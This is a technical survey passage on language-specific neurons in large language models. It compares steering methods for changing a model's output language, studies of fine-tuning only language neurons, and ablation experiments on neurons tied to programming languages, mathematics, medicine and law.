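The average scores for Llama and Aya are calculated differently. Llama's combines the averages of the two measures, while Aya's averages the score over the languages. Averaging Llama's score over the languages gives 81.9 for difference-in-means, 77.9 for LAPE and 63.7 for the English instruction, so the order stays the same.

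On Llama, difference-in-means clearly outperforms LAPE, doing better in 23 of the 32 languages, worse in eight, and equally well in Indonesian. Over 40% of the total gap comes from Danish and Norwegian. Only 38% of LAPE's "Danish" answers were in Danish, although their relevance was 90%, so the model was mostly giving relevant answers in the wrong language. The neurons that Danish shares with Swedish are a plausible cause, but they can't be the whole explanation, because in Aya LAPE gets Danish right 99.7% of the time and difference-in-means only 69%.

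On Aya, a model built for multilingual use, LAPE is slightly ahead of difference-in-means, and a plain instruction beats both. The summary that steering outperforms prompting therefore holds only for Llama, which mostly didn't follow the short instruction at the end of the question. When told to respond in English, it did so 3.7% of the time, barely more than the share of questions already in English. The benchmark didn't include a stronger instruction, but it used the best layer and strength for each steering method.

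Even in Llama, at least one of the two instructions beat difference-in-means in Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian, Kazakh, Swahili and Slovak, mostly by large margins. Steering tends to fail in the languages a model handles worst. In Maltese, for example, the English instruction scored 68.7, compared with 15.6 for difference-in-means and 20.8 for LAPE.

LAPE's results here seem to conflict with the sign experiment, where it almost never moved the model out of English. Such a failure would lower an average over 32 source languages by only about three points, so the average could hide it. But LAPE got 98.7% of the answers into Ukrainian, which is too high for English to have failed that way. The two experiments used different versions of Llama-3.1-8B, different prompts and different interventions, so the sign experiment doesn't show that LAPE can never steer a model away from English.

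The best strength for difference-in-means depends on the layer. In Llama, a strength of 1 was enough in early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. A high strength in an early layer made the text incoherent, probably because it disrupted the computations in later layers. For Aya, the best setting was layer 4 with a strength of 10, so the settings don't carry over from one model to another.

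### Sparse features and sparse dimensions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are usually easier to interpret than neurons because each tends to respond to one thing. In *CLaS-Bench*, computing the difference in means over these features worked much worse than computing it on the residual stream. However, ready-made autoencoders existed for only five of Llama's layers, and the method used every feature that differed between the languages.

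In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) run about 100 sentences in the target language through the model and keep the features that are active in every sentence. They do the same with strings of random tokens and discard every feature that is also active there, since it can't depend on the language. Fewer than five features per language remain in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vector is the sum of the directions of the strongest remaining features, each weighted by the feature's average activation.

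Without the filtering, the share of outputs in the right language falls to about an eighteenth, because most features that are always active on German text respond to things like punctuation and spaces. English is again the exception. It has fewer features than other languages, and ablating them does almost no damage.

They tested the method on 12 languages and three models, using a translation prompt that doesn't name the target. The first score below multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU of those outputs. In the second test, the model reads an English passage and has to answer a question about it in one of five other languages. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer. Both columns are averages over the three models:

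| Method | Translation, accuracy × BLEU | Answers to questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Difference in means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, difference in means | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| Sparse residual dimensions | 10.3 | 13.2 |

LangFIR is only slightly better than difference-in-means. Its main advantage is that it needs no text in other languages and works with as few as ten sentences, provided the model already has a trained autoencoder. Wong and colleagues didn't test language neurons, so there is no direct comparison between them and the features LangFIR selects.

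Sparse residual dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2025, are individual coordinates of the residual stream whose values differ between languages. The original method overrides these values. Wong and colleagues instead combined the dimensions into a vector and added it, as in the other methods, which may have put this method at a disadvantage. The table shows the score for the version that uses parallel sentences. The version that uses only one language scored lower on both tests.

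Prompting works much better than steering on translation but worse on question answering, where the models almost always kept writing English after the long English passage. The F1 scores overstate how well the methods solve question answering. A model without steering already scores 13.2, presumably because names and numbers look the same in several languages, so LangFIR adds about six points.

A ranking of steering methods on one benchmark may also not hold on another. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates one language from the rest, scored 23.6 for Llama in *CLaS-Bench*, far behind difference-in-means at 84.5. In Wong and colleagues' translation test, it came second among the steering methods for Llama, with 22.7 against 22.2 for difference-in-means. The tasks differ, but such a large reversal suggests that the choice of layer and steering strength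 matters a lot.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use sparse features to try to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. On prompts that don't ask for a language, they measure the default over the first three tokens of the response, as the total probability of the target language's tokens minus that of English tokens. This shows which language the model favours at the start of its response, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer.

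### When to use neurons, and how steering fails

If you can change the prompt and the model follows it, naming the language there is enough. Steering is useful when the model ignores the instruction, as Llama often did, or when a long passage in another language overrides it. Difference-in-means is then the natural method to try first because it needs only one vector and one layer. Steering with neurons makes sense if you have already identified them for another purpose or don't want to search for a layer, since in *CLaS-Bench* this worked in both models at the same strength, using the plain average. It also suits researchers who want to learn what the neurons do as well as change the language.

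The failures are easy to recognise in the sample outputs that *CLaS-Bench* prints:

- **Mixed languages or scripts.** A push that is too weak, or in the wrong direction, changes some words and leaves the rest. One method steered a Spanish answer towards German and got "Methodos" and "Meditación und Yoga" in an otherwise Spanish text. Another inserted the English word "ability" into a Korean sentence.
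- **Repetition.** Steering with principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, made Llama repeat the same Korean phrase about managing time. Averaged over all languages, the method's relevance was only 8.9.
- **Right language, wrong content.** With LAPE neurons, 99.5% of Aya's answers to be given in Swahili were in Swahili, but their relevance was 14.2. Under the two prompts it was 48.0 and 60.9, so the low score isn't simply due to a grader that can't read Swahili.

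A language identifier can miss subtler errors. A concert review steered into Slovak with LAPE neurons contains malformed words such as "zážok" instead of "zážitok" (experience), yet the identifier still classified 98.5% of that method's Slovak answers as Slovak.

Averages can also hide failures. Suppose steering turns half the answers into gibberish in the target language and leaves the other half as perfect answers in the source language. The right-language rate and the average relevance are both 50%, so the steering score is also 50, although no answer is usable. Counting the answers that are both relevant and in the right language is safer. Wong and colleagues' translation score comes close to this, because it measures quality only on outputs in the target language.

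## Fine-tuning language neurons to improve a language

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on more text, so it can teach the model a language it handles badly. Several groups have fine-tuned only the language neurons, on the theory that the neurons a model needs for Swahili, for example, are also the best ones to train to improve its Swahili. Zhao and colleagues gained two to four points from 400 documents per language, but Mondal and colleagues gained almost nothing.

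### Why a necessary neuron may not be worth training

Ablation shows how much the model relies on what a neuron does now, which is a different matter from how much better the neuron could get. The two come apart even in a simple calculation. At one position in a text, neuron $j$ adds $h_j u_j$ to its block's output, where $h_j$ is its activity and $u_j$ its output weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. Ablating the neuron, or training its output weights for one small step of size $\eta$, changes the loss by roughly

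$$\text{ablation: } -h_j\,(u_j \cdot g), \qquad \text{training: } -\eta\, h_j^2\, \lVert g \rVert^2 .$$

The effect of ablating a neuron depends on $u_j$, the vector the neuron currently writes. The gain from training it depends instead on how active the neuron is and on $g$, which is the same for every neuron in the block. If $u_j$ is useless, ablating the neuron has no effect, but training can still make it useful.

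Conversely, more training sometimes won't improve a neuron even if ablating it would ruin the model's French. Over a long text, the steps from different positions add up and can cancel out, and a neuron whose steps cancel already writes close to the best vector it can.

So random neurons should also be able to learn a language, provided they are active on it. Neurons that barely activate on the training text should learn little from it.

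### Zhao and colleagues: 400 documents per language

Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a base model, to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles. They changed only the neurons that parallel detection had found for the article's language, around 0.1% of the parameters. As a control, they trained the same number of random neurons on 400 documents. They didn't compare the method with training the whole model or with any other parameter-efficient fine-tuning method.

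For German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, 400 documents raised scores by 3.4 points on school mathematics, 4.4 on reading, 4.3 on commonsense questions and 2.3 on summarisation, an average of 3.6. With 800 documents the scores were worse than with 400, which Zhao and colleagues put down to overfitting to Wikipedia. They also trained separate models for four languages with less training data, and report an average gain of 2.3 points. These are the average scores on the same four tasks:

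| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Thai | Arabic | Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| Random | 32.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Detected | 34.9 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 44.6 |

Fine-tuning the detected neurons clearly works better than fine-tuning random ones. But English gained 3.5 points on average across the four models, more than any of the languages used for fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that different languages have separate parameters. It looks more like evidence against that, because training neurons used only for Thai or Swahili shouldn't improve English.

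Parallel detection also selects neurons that are necessary for every language, and training those could improve performance in all of them. The model may also have become better at giving answers in a format the tests accept. Either would explain the English gain and could explain part of the gains in the other languages.

### Mondal and colleagues: English examples and a masked update

Mondal and colleagues studied whether language neurons help a model transfer a skill from English to a weaker language. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 English examples from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. The fine-tuning data included no text in those three languages.

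They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows. To confine it to language neurons, they multiply it entry by entry with a mask $M$ of ones and zeros:

$$W' = W + M \otimes (BA).$$

If each row of $W$ holds one neuron's input weights, the mask has a row of ones for each language neuron and zeros everywhere else, so the other neurons keep their old weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, such a matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 58.7 million weights. With $r = 64$, the value used in these experiments, $B$ and $A$ together have about 1.2 million. Each language neuron has its own 64 coefficients in $B$, and all language neurons share $A$.

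Alongside these neurons, Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers and the classification head, the part that outputs the label. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1, with language neurons chosen by LAPE:

| Feed-forward neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language's neurons | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
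| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random, ten per layer | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

No score changed by more than 0.4 points, and training random neurons worked as well as training language neurons. Selecting neurons with their own 90th-percentile rule gave similar results. However, they report language-neuron training only for this task and model. For Mistral Nemo they report results only for random neurons, and for XQuAD, the question-answering test, they report no fine-tuning results.

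#### Raising activations without training

The case against language neurons also rests on a second experiment, which covers both models and both tasks. Mondal and colleagues fixed the target language's neurons at their mean or 90th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language, hoping to strengthen it. Each row below covers 12 combinations of model, selection rule and language, with changes in percentage points:

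| Test | Activations fixed at | Average change | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | Mean | −2.4 | +0.4 | −13.1 |
| XNLI, accuracy | 90th percentile | −1.9 | +0.6 | −9.2 |
| XQuAD, exact match | Mean | −9.2 | +5 | −46 |
| XQuAD, exact match | 90th percentile | −14.2 | +1 | −53 |

Their summary that gains stay below one point is right for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where a few scattered combinations gained two to five points. The losses on XQuAD were far larger than the gains.

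This is weak evidence about where to improve a language, though. Fixing a neuron at a constant value removes its variation from word to word, even if that value is typical of Hindi. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* fixed neurons at their maximum instead. In the neurons' own language, this slightly improved performance on regional knowledge in all six models, but slightly reduced it on cause and effect in four of them.

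### What could explain the conflict

The two fine-tuning experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Mondal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Important in every document of the language, in feed-forward and attention blocks | Chosen by LAPE or the 90th-percentile rule, in feed-forward blocks only |
| Training data | 400 Wikipedia documents in the target language | 100,000 English task examples |
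| Attention layers | Only the detected neurons | Trained in every run |
| Tests | Mathematics, reading, commonsense, summarisation | XNLI |

The most likely explanation is that the training data was in English. Many of LAPE's Hindi neurons will be nearly inactive on English examples, so by the calculation above their gradients will be small. The optimiser that Mondal and colleagues used rescales small gradients, so the weights may have moved anyway, but English sentences determined the direction. This probably did little to improve how the neurons process Hindi.

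Every run also trained the attention layers, which left less for neuron training to improve. Mondal and colleagues point out that those layers had probably learned most of what could be learned from the English examples. They also used a low learning rate on XNLI, one millionth. A later study that trained language neurons successfully used a rate a hundred times higher.

The choice of neurons matters too, because LAPE leaves out the neurons that every language uses. If those neurons produced the gains that Zhao and colleagues found, training LAPE's neurons on the same text wouldn't reproduce them. The two results are therefore compatible. Training a small set of neurons on text in a language can improve the model in that language, while training another language's neurons on English examples doesn't improve the model in that other language.

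### Twelve languages and 100 million tokens

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* trains LAPE neurons on text in the target language. It covers twelve languages, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali, with up to 100 million tokens of web text for each. The method freezes the attention layers and trains all the weights of each selected neuron, with no low-rank restriction. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights, and the number of selected neurons ranges from 1,150 for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh.

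The paper has much better baselines than the two earlier studies. One is ordinary LoRA on the feed-forward blocks, with about as many trained parameters. Another is IA³, which only learns to rescale some of the model's internal values. These are Llama's average scores over the twelve languages, with translation averaged over four tests and general ability over six English benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Translation | Reading | Topic of a text | General ability |
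|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 63.1 |
| Language neurons | 22.4 | 66.8 | 44.9 | 63.0 |
| Random neurons | 22.1 | 59.8 | 34.1 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 20.7 | 56.6 | 33.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 19.2 | 64.3 | 42.2 | 63.2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 18.0 | 38.4 | 21.7 | 38.6 |
| All weights | 9.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 25.5 |

Training random neurons produced over 90% of the gain in translation. This fits the idea that any active neuron can learn, and it suggests that random neurons failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiment because 400 documents were too few to train them. The language neurons stand out because training them did little damage elsewhere, while training random neurons lowered reading scores by almost seven points and general ability scores by over four.

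Some of that damage may have little to do with language. With all its weights trained, the model scored 21.2 on a reading test where guessing would score 25, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Training on plain web text can make a model worse at answering in the required format, and training only the language neurons may harm this ability less.

The neurons' layers could explain this. The random neurons are spread evenly over the model, while LAPE's are concentrated in the later layers, where changes may do less harm to the model's reasoning. Without a layer-matched control, we can't tell whether the particular neurons matter or only the layers they are in.

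The advantage is also less clear in Mistral Nemo. Training random neurons gave a higher average score in the target language than training language neurons in at least six of the twelve languages: Afrikaans, Georgian, Latvian, Macedonian, Maltese and Slovak. For Maltese, the score rose from 18.9 to 36.6 with language neurons and to 36.9 with random ones. Training language neurons still reduced general ability less in all six languages, but it didn't fully preserve that ability as it did in Llama. For Welsh, general ability fell from 67.8 to 60.9 with language neurons and to 56.0 with random ones.

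As the training text grew from 50 to 200 million tokens, Llama kept improving in five of the seven languages tested but got worse in Lithuanian and Maltese. Training small sets of neurons on more text therefore does not always cause the decline that Zhao and colleagues saw after 400 documents.

The training mostly changed what the neurons output rather than when they fire. In the later layers, their output weights changed three to five times as much as their input weights.

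### What happens to language neurons as a language improves

Two studies compared models before and after training and found that they had fewer language neurons for a language after getting better at it. You might expect them to have more if these neurons were where a model stores its ability in the language. Neither study restricted the training to language neurons.

Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-eus-8B, the same model after further training on Basque text. They used LAPE to find the neurons specific to Basque, Spanish, French and English in each model. Llama-eus-8B had about 17% fewer Basque neurons than the original model, but more neurons for the other three languages. Ablating the Basque neurons in the original model raised perplexity more in Basque than in the other languages, but this was no longer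 true in the adapted model.

They hypothesise that a model's knowledge of its main languages spreads over so many neurons that the specialised ones lose their role. This would also fit English, which has few language neurons in both models. They say the hypothesis still needs testing. The neuron counts are weak support for it, because LAPE selects a fixed share of neurons, so a fall in Basque neurons leaves more room for the other languages. The ablation result is more informative because it shows the adapted model no longer depends on these neurons for Basque in the same way.

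Zhang and colleagues, who separated language-specific neurons from those related to several languages, studied a training method that rewards agreement with English. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem in a language such as German. A translation model scores how well each answer matches the model's English answer, and training makes the better-matching answers more likely.

Training on Chinese and German alone raised average accuracy over ten languages from 57.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy in French, which wasn't used in training, rose from 56.8% to 69.2%. The two trained languages lost 37 language-specific neurons on average and gained 232 that they share with other languages. The remaining languages changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205.

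These shifts are modest. Before training, the average non-English language had 613 specific neurons and 2,006 shared ones, and more than 90% of the neurons in each group stayed the same. The study also didn't test whether the new shared neurons caused the improvement. But its results, like the small gains from steering text towards shared experts, suggest that a model can get better at a language by relying more on what languages share.

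### An experiment that would decide it

To find out whether language neurons are a good place to improve a language, you could take one base model and one weak language and train four sets of neurons of equal size:

- neurons chosen by LAPE;
- neurons that parallel detection finds for the weak language but not for English;
- neurons that parallel detection finds for every language;
- random neurons from the same layers as LAPE's, and equally active on the weak language.

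Each set would need two training runs, one on text in the weak language and one on English task examples. The attention layers would stay frozen in both runs, and the learning rate would be tuned separately for each set. The tests would cover the weak language, English and a third language.

If training LAPE's neurons improves the weak language more than training the matched random ones, or improves it equally with less damage to English, then the choice of neurons matters. A tie on both measures would mean that the layers explain the advantage in Llama. If training the neurons common to every language produces the largest gains, including in English, then Zhao and colleagues probably improved the model in general. If training LAPE's neurons on text in the weak language improves the model in that language, but training them on English examples does not, then the choice of training data explains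 why Mondal and colleagues found no improvement.

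## Neurons for code, mathematics and medicine

Researchers have used the same methods to look for neurons tied to a subject, such as medicine, or to a programming language. As with neurons for human languages, showing that these neurons are specific requires measuring on-target damage, off-target damage and the damage from a matched control. Several studies report only one or two of these.

### Why domains are harder to separate

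A researcher can compare the same sentence in French and Chinese, which keeps the content fixed and changes only the language. A medical question about kidney failure has no equivalent in law, so a medical test and a law test differ in vocabulary, answer format and difficulty as well as subject. The boundaries between subjects are also vague. A question about drug doses involves both medicine and arithmetic, and a program that calculates compound interest involves code, mathematics and finance.

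Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, instead kept the reasoning fixed and varied its form. They expressed 18 kinds of reasoning, such as a syllogism or finding a greatest common divisor, in three natural languages, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They checked whether the internal states of five models were more alike for the same reasoning or for the same form. The correlation with reasoning peaked at 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the correlation with form peaked at 0.43 to 0.53. A search for neurons that distinguish code from prose will therefore tend to find neurons for what code looks like.

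Yuan and Su also copied a model's state at the last token of an English version into its run on another version. When the other version was in mathematical notation, 65–73% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 16–22% when it was in Python. They conclude that models separate statements from procedures. However, only 27–50% stayed the same when the other version was in Chinese prose, less than for mathematics, so the measure may mostly reflect which symbols can come next.

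The format of a question also affects which neurons are selected. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in six models on nine groups of text. The groups covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each in a free-answer and a multiple-choice version, and code in a free-answer version only. Two samples from the same group shared 61–67% of their top neurons on average, but the two formats of the same subject shared only 35%. Selecting neurons on medical multiple-choice questions therefore partly selects for the multiple-choice format.

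Ablation can also lower scores more on tests that require longer answers. If an ablation gives a model a 1% chance at each token of making an error that ruins its answer, the model will still give the right letter on 99% of the multiple-choice questions it could answer before, but it will complete only 5% of 300-token solutions without such an error.

Zhou and colleagues' random control suggests that this effect can be very large. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they removed a random 25% of the neurons in the experts. Scores on two programming tests and a mathematics test fell from 87–96% to below 1%. On five tests with fixed answer options, the model still scored within 14 points of a version missing the least important 25% of its neurons. If you looked only at which tests the model failed, you could mistake this random set for code and mathematics neurons. This is another reason to compare the effects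 of different ablations on the same test, as Li and Subramani's specificity gap does.

### Programming languages

Programming languages are the domains most like natural languages, because a programmer can write the same program in several of them. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. They selected about 400 neurons per language in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, zeroed each set and measured the change in perplexity on every language. Ablating the English neurons did little harm to the models' performance on code. But the researchers had trouble finding neurons for C# and Java that they could ablate without also harming performance on the other programming languages.

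The way LAPE scores neurons makes this likely. Many programming languages share words such as "if", "while" and "return". A neuron that fires equally for eight of the twelve languages has an entropy of 2.08, close to the maximum of 2.48, so LAPE will probably reject it even if the model relies on it for Java. The model's internal states for C# programs were also the most similar to its states for the same programs in other languages.

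Yin and colleagues got even worse results from LAPE when they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could still write working programs. Ablating LAPE's Python neurons lowered the Python score by 7.7% and the JavaScript score by 36.4%. Ablating its Java neurons slightly raised the Java score.

Their own method, which multiplies activation by gradient and then compares languages, worked much better. The neurons it assigned to the five languages made up less than 0.7% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.5% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, counting units in attention blocks as well as feed-forward neurons. The test was HumanEval-X, in which the model gets three attempts at each programming problem and succeeds if one of them passes all the checks. These are the percentages of problems solved:

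| Language | Llama, intact | Own neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Qwen, intact | Own neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Java | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

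In all ten cases, ablating a language's own neurons does more harm than ablating the same number of random ones. The margin is smallest for Python in Qwen, at 11 points.

Some of the random sets also did a lot of damage. In Llama, zeroing 2,290 random neurons, 0.17% of the total, lowered the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 25.0%, yet a random set twice as large lowered it only to 37.2%. The result probably depends on whether the set includes a few neurons that the whole model needs. Averaging over several random sets would give a more reliable baseline.

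#### Damage to related languages

Ablating the C++ neurons lowered the Java score by 35.8% in Llama and 23.8% in Qwen, while ablating random sets of the same size lowered it by 14.8% and 0.8%. This is good evidence that the two languages share neurons. Ablating the Java neurons lowered the C++ score by only 9.0% in Llama and 6.2% in Qwen.

The selection rule may have caused this asymmetry. A neuron counts as a C++ neuron if its score on C++ is at least 1.5 times its next highest score, even if it also matters for Java. If C++ text tends to produce higher scores, many of the shared neurons will be on the C++ list.

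Ablating the Python neurons hurt JavaScript far more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the JavaScript score fell from 40.9% to 9.2%, a drop of 77.6%, almost as large as the 82.9% drop in Python itself. In Qwen, JavaScript fell by only 1.2%. Yin and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data could be responsible. Kargaran and colleagues offer some support for the link in Llama, since they found that JavaScript's internal states matched Python's better than any other language's did. But the dependence goes only one way, because ablating Llama's JavaScript neurons improved its Python score.

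Ablating the 9,400 Python neurons in Qwen lowered its Go score by 4.3%, compared with 27.3% for random neurons. This can happen because the 1.5 rule excludes neurons that every language needs, while a random draw includes some of them. Another language's neurons are therefore a fairer baseline for off-target damage.

Yin and colleagues also zeroed a set of neurons that were important for all five languages, 0.9% of the total in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. Both models then failed every problem. Zeroing random sets of the same size lowered scores by 49–77%, so much of the drop would have happened whichever neurons were zeroed.

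#### Where the languages meet

Programming languages show a pattern across layers similar to the one in natural languages. Yin and colleagues compared the internal states for the same function written in different programming languages, and before and after renaming its variables. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the states were consistently similar in layers 8 to 15. A simple classifier that identified each token's grammatical role did worst around layer 9 and recovered towards the output.

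Kargaran and colleagues found that most of the neurons identified with LAPE were in the first layers, with a smaller peak about three quarters of the way through the model. Neurons exclusive to one programming language tended to be near the output.

Yin and colleagues also used the neurons to choose which weights to fine-tune, and report that the model forgot less than with LoRA. However, they trained all the weights in any module that contained a selected neuron, so their experiment tests the choice of weight matrices more than the choice of neurons.

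### Code and mathematics in mixture-of-experts models

Zhou and colleagues score neurons much as parallel detection does, but they also multiply the activity at each position by the weight that the router gives to the neuron's expert:

$$I_i^e(D) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_i^e \rVert_2 .$$

Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ at position $t$ of the text $D$, $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight, and $w_i^e$ holds the output weights. $p^e(t)$ is zero if the router doesn't choose the expert.

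For each group of text, they zeroed the top 10% of neurons in every layer. HumanEval and MBPP test short Python programs, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The table gives scores in per cent, with mathematics neurons selected on free-answer text:

| Model | HumanEval, intact | Random 10% zeroed | Code neurons zeroed | GSM8K, intact | Random 10% zeroed | Mathematics neurons zeroed |
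|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.2 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 0.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 91.5 | 85.6 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 88.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 43.9 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 37.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 |

No model scored above 0.4% on MBPP without its code neurons. Ablating a random 10% of neurons did limited harm, unlike ablating a random 25% in Qwen3, so the choice of neurons matters.

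These results show that the models need these neurons for code and mathematics, but not whether they also need them for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain, so they report no mathematics score for a model with its code neurons ablated. They also kept shared neurons in every set. When they selected the top 6.25%, only 28–40% of a group's neurons, on average, belonged to that group alone.

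After ablation, Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to no longer work at all. It scored zero on code, almost zero on mathematics, and close to chance on multiple-choice tests: about 50% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, and 25–30% on Chinese exams with four. Ablating a 10% set doesn't always have this effect. In Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, ablating the neurons selected on free-form chat lowered scores on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, another common-sense test, by less than six points.

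The format problem is clearest in the Chinese exams. Qwen3.5 scored 84.4% on CEval, a multiple-choice exam. Its score fell to 76.8% after ablating neurons selected on free-form Chinese text, and to 37.4% after ablating neurons selected on Chinese multiple-choice questions. Both sets were selected on Chinese text and had the same number of neurons, so most of the larger drop probably comes from the question format or exam content rather than the language.

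The division into domains appears early in training, but the neurons involved keep changing. After OLMoE had trained on 20 billion tokens, two samples from the same group shared 70.5% of their top neurons, while samples from different groups shared 20.8%. The finished model had similar figures, 74.3% and 23.7%. But the neuron rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34, so a list of code neurons from an early checkpoint would be largely out of date by the end of pretraining.

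### Medicine and law

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through several models and ranked neurons by their average activation. Zeroing the top 1%, 5% and 100% of the identified neurons in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families reduced performance on medical benchmarks by 20%, 62.6% and 93%, respectively.

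High activation on medical text doesn't show that a neuron is specific to medicine. Like the frequency rule for languages, this ranking doesn't compare domains, so neurons that respond to English prose or long sentences could rank highest. Tanwar and colleagues tested only medical benchmarks, so the same ablation might have worsened answers about history just as much. They also report these averages without comparing them to the effect of ablating random neurons.

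Another of their results suggests that many of the active neurons are general. They expected models with extra medical training to activate more neurons on medical articles than the corresponding general models, but the proportions were similar.

Zhou and colleagues included a random control in their medical experiments, but the results are hard to interpret. They tested the models on 500 PubMedQA questions about research abstracts, each answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Ablating either set of medical neurons lowered accuracy in five models, by 4.8 to 38.0 points. In Qwen1.5-MoE it raised accuracy, from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The intact Qwen1.5-MoE answered "maybe" to 472 of the questions, and ablation changed which answer it gave most often. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%, more than the intact GLM-4.7-Flash did.

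#### Seven tasks in seven models

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, measured all three kinds of damage. They used multiple-choice questions on Chinese, American and Swiss law, the medical exam MedQA, GSM8K, a test of physical common sense called PIQA, and translation. For each task they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, zeroed the top 0.5%, and tested the model on all seven tasks. These are some of the results for the task whose neurons they zeroed, in per cent:

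| Model and test | Intact | Own neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 68.2 | 0.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.1 | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, medicine | 61.3 | 0.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Chinese law | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 5.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

A score of 0.3% on MedQA means that the model has almost stopped giving usable answers, since a model that had lost only its medical knowledge could still guess and should score at least 20%. These neurons are necessary for answering the test questions, but they may have more to do with producing an answer than with medicine.

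The damage to other tasks varied between models. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, ablating the neurons for one task brought performance on nearly every task close to zero. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, it mostly affected the task used to identify the neurons. In Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the mathematics neurons mostly affected mathematics, but ablating most of the other sets caused general damage.

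Onami and colleagues then left out the neurons that ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks and repeated the ablation. In every model, ablating each remaining set mainly damaged its own task. In Qwen3-8B, the shared neurons must have caused most of the damage to other tasks, even though they were only 316 of the 5,529 selected for each task. They made up a much larger share in Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of 5,570.

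The apparent specificity in two of the three cleanest models is less convincing, because some of their scores were already so low that ablating another task's neurons could hardly reduce them. Before any ablation, Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on the physical common-sense test and 2.4% on Chinese law, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 5.0% on medicine and 6.2% on Chinese law. Zeroing random neurons in GPT-OSS-20B raised its medical score to 23.0%, so the intact model's low score probably reflects unusable answers.

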